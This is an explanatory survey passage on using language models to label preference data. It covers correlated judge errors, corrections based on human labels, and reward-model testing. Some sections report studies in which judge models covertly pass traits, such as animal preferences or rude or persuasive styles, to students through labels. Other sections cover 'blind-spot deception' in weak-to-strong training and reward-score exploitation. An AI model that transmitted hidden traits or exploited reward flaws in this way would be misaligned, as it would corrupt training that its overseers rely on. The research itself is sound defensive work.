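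Work from 2026 estimates how much a panel of judges loses this way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority choice of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

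effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, about 2.6. For people, the figure was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the data set. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

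Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 on preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open models were worth 3.5 independent votes on such pairs, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. These errors can easily make the evidence look stronger than it is. In samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair only once.

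A panel can still be more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found this with 21 judge set-ups, although it estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli's different result on whether panels beat their best member may be due to the tasks or to how much the judges differed in accuracy. Both studies found that most of the additional votes added little.

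### Traits passed on through labels

A judge might also pass on a trait unrelated to the responses it compares. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student copy continued sequences of numbers, and the judge copy was told that it loved a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers measured how much this instruction raised or lowered the judge's probability of producing each of five sequences. They labeled the sequence with the largest rise as preferred and the one with the largest fall as rejected.

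They then trained students on these pairs, or on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and asked them to choose a favourite animal. The student trained on the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the student trained on reversed labels did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. Chance is 50%, so the cat and lion students had picked up a preference from labels on pairs of number sequences, but the panda student had not.

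The effect mostly disappeared when the judge read two sequences and named the one it preferred, which is closer to ordinary labelling. The figures were then 0%, 12% and 34%, so the preference moved in the wrong direction. When the judge was trained to love the animal instead of being instructed to, the figure rose to 84% for lions but was still only 2% for cats.

Kim and Choi (October 2026) followed this up in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* with a form of training in which a judge scores eight attempts at each prompt and the student learns to favour the better-scoring ones. The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote invented syllables or numbers. The researchers paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. They established that the preference transferred to the student in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text and animals. The effects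 were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the 17 combinations, the student's actual answers did not measurably change.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They also report that judges made to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass those tendencies on to the student's answers, which would matter more than a preference for otters. But in both studies, the clear results relied on the judge's internal probabilities for a text rather than its stated verdict. For ordinary preference labels, the danger of transmitted traits is therefore less well established than the danger of a shared preference for jargon or vagueness. Using a proposer and selector from a different family than the model in training is an easy precaution.

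### When the proposer and selector share an error

None of these experiments had one model propose and another choose, but their results indicate what would happen. Suppose a proposer suggests a label for each of 10,000 pairs, 2,000 suggestions are wrong, and the selector accepts all the correct ones. If the selector also rejects 80% of the wrong suggestions, 400 errors remain and the two models agree on 84% of the pairs. If it shares the proposer's bias toward long answers and rejects only 20% of the wrong suggestions, 1,600 errors remain and agreement rises to 96%. A developer who used agreement to choose between these selectors would pick the one that leaves more errors.

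A selector without the bias can still reproduce it by faithfully applying a biased criterion, such as the earlier example "covers the topic in detail". Leakage could have a similar effect. If one response in a pair comes from a model trained on the proposer's answers, the proposer may write criteria that describe its own style, and a selector applying them could favor that response. Changing the selector's model family would not fix either problem, because the selector would already be applying the criteria correctly.

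A person is more likely to notice some of these errors, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred the shorter and plainer versions. But a person can also anchor on the model's proposal and make the same error.

### When the selector is too weak to notice

A small selector may be uncertain about exactly the pairs the proposer gets wrong. A stronger model trained on the selector's choices can then learn something worse than uncertainty. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied this training step in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They trained a weak model on human preferences, had it relabel other pairs, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They used two public preference datasets and four combinations of training methods.

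Osooli and colleagues' main measure is the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model was unsure. Suppose the margin for confidence is 0.1. If the weak model gives the response that people preferred a score of 0.52 and the strong model gives it 0.20, the case counts, because 0.52 is within 0.1 of an even split and 0.20 is more than 0.1 below it. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't require an intention to deceive. Such cases were most strongly associated with high variance in the strong model's scores. Osooli and colleagues suggest using that variance as an early warning, but an association across a few training set-ups doesn't yet make it a reliable one. A developer who stores only the weak model's label, A or B, loses the record of its uncertainty.

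Labels from weaker models can also work well. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion already trained for the task. The smaller models averaged 79.2% accuracy, and training on their labels raised the larger models from 75.1% to 82.5%. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). A weak selector is therefore most useful when it has knowledge that the stronger model lacks.

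### When the proposer leaves out a minority

As the 80/20 split of pizza essays showed, leaving out a minority's purpose can lose information even when every label is defensible. This also changes what a reward model learns. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A for a certain kind of request and 30% prefer B. If 1,000 people each label one such pair, about 300 labels will favour B, and a reward model will learn a score difference of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If the proposer instead always describes the majority's purpose, the selector has no mistake to catch and correctly chooses A every time. All 1,000 labels then favour A, and the reward model learns as large a score difference as its training allows.

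A panel of model judges is unlikely to reveal how many people disagree with the majority. If 70% of people prefer A, nine people drawn at random would all choose it only about 4% of the time (0.7 to the ninth power). Nine judges that have each learned to give the most common answer would all choose A every time.

Kohli's data come closest to a direct test, because 100 people labelled every item and their disagreements are known. Kohli concludes that shared errors severely limit how well a panel of models can reproduce the pattern of human disagreement. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine judges missed the answer that most people gave, which shows that several models can overlook the same view. The task tested language understanding, not whose values the judges represent, so the results don't show which groups of people would lose most in preference data.

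### Noise and bias in unaided human labels

Labels from people working without a model can be biased as well as noisy. The training labels favoured lists 65.5% of the time, which shows a shared human preference for them if the labels are as human as Bharadwaj and colleagues describe. Whether this preference is an error is debatable, since a list is sometimes easier to use and sometimes only looks more organised.

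Labelling under stress, or reading distressing material for long periods, might also change which kind of response people prefer. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their preferences could move in the same direction, and pooling their labels would not cancel the change. This is a hypothesis, not a measured effect, so it is a reason to record working conditions and compare labels from early and late in a shift, but not to distrust existing data.

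Models can also weigh the qualities of a response much as people do when they judge it, but they match people much less closely when they write responses themselves. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim et al., 2024) ranked factors such as length, fluency and factual accuracy by how strongly each was associated with being preferred. When eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged existing responses, the best model's ranking correlated at 0.822 with the human ranking. When the models instead wrote responses meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5, the best correlation was only 0.289. The summaries GPT-4o wrote to earn higher scores were almost always longer. They also used more words that were not in the source, which people disliked.

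This supports using models as judges more than as proposers. A proposer has to write context, criteria and model answers, and its writing may reflect preferences that its judgements do not. The rubric gap described earlier is consistent with this. But the study covers models from 2024, and a model can weigh the factors correctly on average and still misjudge particular kinds of pair.

Human labels therefore expose some biases better than others. They can reveal a reward model's bias toward jargon, because people mostly don't share it. Comparing the model with human labels would show almost nothing wrong with its treatment of lists, because people and reward models are biased in the same direction there.

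## Testing the labels and correcting them with independent human judgements

A developer can use a few hundred human labels to find out how often the pipeline is wrong and at which step, provided the labelers see none of its output. The developer can use the same labels to correct figures calculated from a much larger set of model-made labels.

### Drawing and labelling a test sample

The developer first draws a random sample from all the pairs that entered the pipeline, including those the filter later removed, because a sample of only the kept pairs can't show whether the filter removed good data. Pairs that share a prompt should either all go into the test or all stay out of it, because an example already used in the pipeline could reveal the answer. The developer must also not use the sample in later decisions about prompts, rubrics and thresholds.

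At least three people then label each pair. They see the prompt and the two responses in random order, with no suggested label, context, criterion or critique. They can search for facts and run code, but they can't consult a language model. They can also answer that the choice depends on something the prompt leaves out. Labels from people who saw the pipeline's suggestions can't replace these labels, because seeing the suggestions inflates agreement.

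Suppose the pipeline's label matches the human majority on 80% of 500 pairs. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. If only 50 of the pairs concern safety, the standard error for that group, at the same agreement rate, is 5.7 points and the interval is 22 points wide. A developer who wants a precise estimate for a rare kind of pair therefore has to sample more of those pairs, then weight each kind by its real share of the data when calculating overall agreement.

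Known biases affect some groups of pairs, so these groups are worth separating from the start. They include pairs whose shorter response is better, pairs in which only one response uses jargon, and pairs in which one response comes from a model related to the proposer.

### Scoring the proposal and the choice separately

A wrong label can come from a bad proposal or a bad choice, and the two need different fixes. A candidate set can be tested for coverage, meaning whether it includes the correct option. To test a context, a second group of people can read the prompt without the responses and judge whether the context is plausible. A rubric can be tested by how many of the human criteria it includes, but it is more informative to have the selector relabel the same pairs with a human rubric. If accuracy rises sharply, the proposed criteria were at fault.

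Suppose people label 500 pairs and separately judge the proposals:

| Proposal | Pairs | Final label correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 430 | 387 | 90% |
| Flawed | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| All | 500 | 408 | 82% |

If every proposal were sound and the selector stayed 90% accurate, overall accuracy would rise by about 8 points. If the selector made no mistakes on the sound proposals, overall accuracy would rise by about 9 points. Because the gains are similar, the developer could start with whichever fix takes less work. The first estimate is probably too high, because pairs that produce flawed proposals may also be harder to judge.

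The pipeline must also beat simpler ways of spending the same money. The Skywork researchers give example prices of $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a model's. If a pipeline label costs $0.10, a budget of $5,000 buys 10,000 human labels, 100,000 model labels or 50,000 pipeline labels. The developer can train the same reward model on each set and test all three versions on the independent human labels. Comparing only the accuracy of the labels would ignore how many the budget buys with each method. The strong model that proposes labels in the pipeline should also supply the model-only labels, since otherwise the pipeline might win just because it uses a better model.

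### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement between people needs a correction for chance, just as agreement between judges did. Krippendorff's alpha works out the chance level from how often each answer occurs, not from accuracy:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If two people check whether the pipeline's labels are correct and each answers "correct" 90% of the time, they would disagree on 18% of the labels by chance alone. If they actually disagree on 15%, alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.18, or 0.17. If they instead choose between A and B and pick each half the time, chance disagreement is 50%, and the same 15% gives an alpha of 0.70. With that even split, the 71.4% agreement among experts on research reports corresponds to an alpha of about 0.43. Alpha also works with missing labels and more than two labellers. On a five-point scale, it can count "A slightly better"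 against "A much better" as a smaller disagreement than A against B.

A low alpha doesn't show whether annotators were careless or had different preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking labels against an expert works poorly for this reason, and proposes monitoring whether annotators repeat their own choices. An annotator who often disagrees with the group but does so consistently probably has a different preference, while an inconsistent one is adding noise.

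People's inconsistency also limits how often a label can match their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices when asked again. If the two answers were independent draws from the same preference, a perfect predictor would match a single answer at most 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A pipeline that reached 78% on those people could then improve by at most two percentage points.

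### Where people legitimately disagree

A majority label doesn't distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote, so the developer should store every person's answer and test whether the pipeline predicts the split. Among pairs where the pipeline gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred, about 70% of individual human labels should favour A. This check works even with one label per pair, because it pools many pairs.

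If labellers say the choice depends on the purpose, the developer can add context that specifies one and have new people relabel the pair. A rise in agreement suggests that the original split came from the missing purpose. When the split follows known groups, such as doctors and patients, it makes more sense to test the pipeline against each group than against their combined majority.

### Deciding whether a model can replace a labeller

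No fixed level of agreement is good enough for every task, because people also disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a procedure that compares the model with individual people and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the model agrees well enough.

At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and measures how well that person and the model each agree with the others on every item. The model's rate is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person, and the person's rate is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

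model's rate > person's rate − ε

The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model does better than one person on 15 of 100 items, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The model then does at least as well as the person at a rate of 0.80, and the person does at least as well as the model at a rate of 0.85. If the test allows the model's rate to be up to 0.2 lower, the model passes against this person with a p-value of about 0.007. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.2 and the model fails, although the labels are the same. The allowance is a decision about cost, so the developer needs to set it before seeing the results.

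None of six models from 2024 passed the statistical test on 120 expert comparisons from MT-Bench. GPT-4o came closest, matching the majority on 68% of the items and doing at least as well as a randomly chosen expert 77% of the time, but it beat none of the three experts in the test. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. Calderon and colleagues note that the test is harder to pass when people disagree a lot, and each expert labelled only about 82 items.

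The test also needs a fixed group of people, whereas many preference projects collect a few labels from each of many people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item and calculates alpha, then replaces one of the three with the candidate's label and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on resampled items. The candidate passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%.

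On MultiPref, a collection of human preferences, alpha among people was 0.28. Disagreement was therefore 0.72, and a model could lower alpha by at most 0.07 and still pass. With step-by-step prompting, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised alpha to 0.33, and adding GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24. Across 18 models and 20 varied data sets, 35% of the pairings of model and data set passed with that prompt, and 47% passed when each model used its best prompt.

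Passing the test is meaningless when human agreement is very low. In simulations, a candidate that answered at random began to pass when alpha among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. For balanced pairs, an alpha of 0.2 corresponds to about 60% raw agreement. Their preference data for generated images, video and speech fell below this threshold, with alphas of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01.

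A candidate that always follows the majority can pass while ignoring everyone else. In a simulation with two groups of annotators, a candidate that followed the larger group often passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately. If the groups are unknown, a stricter version also fails a candidate that makes the labels much more consistent than people's own. With either version, the developer can test the whole pipeline at once by treating its final label as the candidate.

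### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Independent labels can do more than approve or reject a judge. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. A judge prefers the new model on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs from the same source, the judge prefers it on 60% and people prefer it on 54%. The judge therefore appears to favour the new model by 6 points, and the developer can subtract that bias:

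corrected estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − people's rate on the small sample)

= 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.54) = 0.56

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. It corrects the average but does not show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. The 500 pairs have to be a random sample. If the developer had people label only the pairs that the judge scored with low confidence, the judge's bias on those pairs might be very different from its bias on the rest.

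The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how often the judge and people disagree. Score each label 1 if it favours the new model and 0 otherwise. With N pairs in the large sample and n in the small one,

standard error = √(variance of the judge's labels / N + variance of the judge–human difference / n)

The judge's labels have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. If the judge and people disagree on 25% of the pairs, the difference between their labels has a variance of 0.25 − 0.06², or 0.246. The standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.236 / 10,000 + 0.246 / 500), or about 0.023. The 500 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or 0.022, so adding 10,000 judge labels does not make the estimate more precise. With 10% disagreement, the combined estimate's standard error falls to 0.015.

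*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an improved method that averages the corrected estimate with the one from human labels alone, giving the corrected estimate more weight when the judge's labels closely track people's. With the right weight, this never does worse than human labels alone. In the example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.48 when disagreement is 25%, which gives an estimate of 55.0%, and 0.78 when disagreement is 10%, which gives 55.6%.

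| Judge–human disagreement | Human labels alone | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

With the best weight, combining the 500 human labels with the judge's labels gives an estimate as precise as one from about 650 human labels in the first row and 1,300 in the second. Whether this saves money depends on the price of the judge's labels. At $0.05 each, 10,500 of them cost $525, which would buy another 1,050 human labels. An estimate from all 1,550 human labels would have a standard error of 0.013, lower than any in the table. Correction makes most sense when judge labels cost far less than $0.05 each, or when the developer has already paid for them as training data.

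A high agreement rate does not guarantee that the uncorrected figure is close to the true one. If a judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs and every disagreement favours the new model, the model's measured win rate is 10 points too high. The errors for two models might run in opposite directions, so a developer could trust their order only if their true scores differed by more than 20 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects the estimate in another way, by including the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. An extended version of the method allows the judge's performance to vary between kinds of output.

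### When judge labels can at most double the human sample

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Let b be the true score of the model under evaluation, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and let a be the rate at which the judge's verdicts match the true ones. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is at most 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice their number, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and random sampling, and the method has to work from the scores alone, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.

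The limit doesn't apply to the win-rate example, where b is 0.54 and a is 0.75 or 0.90, because the judge matches people more often than the new model wins. That is why 500 labels could be worth 1,300. But even when the limit doesn't apply, the gain can be small, as the first row of the table shows.

The limit does apply when a developer uses a weaker judge to check a better pipeline. Suppose the pipeline's labels are right 85% of the time (b = 0.85) and a second judge's are right 80% of the time (a = 0.80). Then 500 human labels can be worth at most 1,000. If the two make independent mistakes, the 500 labels are worth only about 640. Shared mistakes would reduce that number further, because the judge would mark the pipeline's errors as correct.

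According to Dorner and colleagues, the upper limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the sample by kind of pair may also help a little.

In practice, the gain was usually less than a factor of two, even where the theorem allowed more. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for all six models. On multiple-choice questions with right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer judges may agree with people more often, but the models they evaluate have improved too.

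### Training on corrected preferences

Correcting a win rate does not repair the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026; not the group that designed CanDist) applies the same idea to training. Its main method, Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), needs a large set of pairs labelled by a judge and a smaller set labelled by both the judge and people.

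Direct preference optimisation trains a model by lowering its loss, which is larger when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. DDPO changes the loss to

average loss with the judge's labels on the large set − average of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label) on the small set

Suppose the model could learn only one number, the probability p that the new model's response wins. It would learn 0.62 from the judge's labels in the example above. With w equal to 1, the corrected loss is −0.56 ln p − 0.44 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.56. A real model learns different probabilities for different pairs, so the human labels must include the kinds of pairs on which the judge is biased.

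The weight w adjusts for differences between the responses in the two sets. Each response in a pair has a ratio, which is its probability under the model that wrote the large set divided by its probability under the model that wrote the small one, and w is the product of the two ratios. If both responses are twice as likely in the large set, the pair counts four times. Weighting can't make up for a type of response that is common in the large set if people never saw it.

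DDPO therefore assumes that the two sets overlap. It also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model in training can represent them. Under these and some technical assumptions, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most a constant times

√(v / N) + √(v × d / n) + √d × (error in the weights)

Here v measures how flexible the model is, and d is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. If d falls from 25% to 10%, the developer needs only 40% as many human labels to keep the second term the same. However, d cannot be low on contested preferences, because even a judge that always picks the more popular response disagrees with everyone who prefers the other.

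The second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. It estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's responses to a reference model's, subtracts the judge's estimated bias, and trains the model to raise the corrected estimate. Xia and colleagues prove that this estimate is as precise as possible when the judge-labelled set is much larger than the human one. But the proof assumes that the estimated preference probabilities converge to people's as the data grow, and a judge with a fixed bias would violate that assumption.

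In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of a set of labels to imitate a judge, then restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. The table gives DDPO's win rates at low randomness. The opponents differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task and source of wrong labels | Mixed labels, uncorrected | DDPO | All original labels | Gap closed |
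|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weaker model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The first three rows are weak evidence about bias, because random flips don't favour any kind of response. In the more realistic last row, Qwen3-1.7B was the judge and Qwen3-30B stood in for the human, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO still helped, but it closed less of the gap. In a similar test on summaries, with Qwen3-30B as the judge and gpt-oss-20b standing in for the human, DIPO raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%. Training on all of gpt-oss-20b's labels gave 84.3%.

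The models trained in these tests were small, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer where the paper gives the size. The DDPO results also don't include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels. In the win-rate example, a judge with 25% disagreement added nothing to 500 human labels under the simple correction. The same could be true here, so a developer who tries DDPO should include that comparison.

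### What reward-model benchmarks add and miss

A developer can also train a reward model on the finished labels and test it on public pairs where the better response is already known. The score is usually the share of pairs on which the reward model ranks the better response higher. RewardBench (2024) is the best-known test of this kind. These tests are inexpensive to run, and because their labels come from outside the pipeline, they can reveal a problem that the finished labels share with the pipeline's own gold labels.

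A higher score may still reflect familiarity with the test. The Skywork researchers found only a weak link between gains on RewardBench and gains on newer reward-model tests. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) describes how a benchmark can lose its value when it becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models, when developers optimise for it too closely, or when its questions leak into training data. A developer should therefore use several tests, including a recent one, and check whether they contain the kinds of pair that matter. GPT-OSS-120B scored much lower on RubricBench than on ordinary benchmarks, which shows how much the choice of pairs can change the result.

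Even a good test can miss rare errors that training will exploit. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved top score to 1% of responses. At most about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain such a response, so the benchmark score falls by two points or less. But if the developer generates 64 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 47% chance of keeping a flawed one (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Reinforcement learning can also make the flaw more common. This is one possible cause of the pattern in *AlpacaFarm*, where reward scores kept rising after people had begun to like the models less.

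### Testing the trained model

The developer therefore has to test how the labels affect the model. They can train one copy on the pipeline's labels, a second on model-only labels and a third on human-only labels, spending the same amount on each set of labels and keeping all other settings the same. People who have seen none of the proposals then compare the copies' answers to new prompts without knowing which copy produced each answer. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether a difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

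If the developer needs more comparisons than people can make, a judge model can make most of them, and the developer can correct the result using a sample of human judgements. The developer has to estimate the correction separately for each pair of copies, because the judge may favour one copy more than another. This is especially likely if the judge is related to the proposer and one copy has trained on the proposer's labels.

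A single win rate doesn't show how a model's behaviour changed. Feedback Forensics, a toolkit from Findeis, measures which traits a set of preference labels encourages and which traits a model displays. If the pipeline's labels favour confident answers more than independent human labels do, and the trained model also becomes more confident, the labels are a likely cause. The developer can then correct those labels, retrain the model and check whether the change goes away.

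Testing the trained model can't replace testing the labels directly. Liu and colleagues call the model's performance an aggregate, delayed and noisy measure of any one annotator's work, because it also depends on the other annotators, the choice of metrics and the training itself. The model might perform poorly because the training run went wrong, even if the labels were good. It might also perform well despite serious labelling errors on a kind of prompt that the test hardly included.
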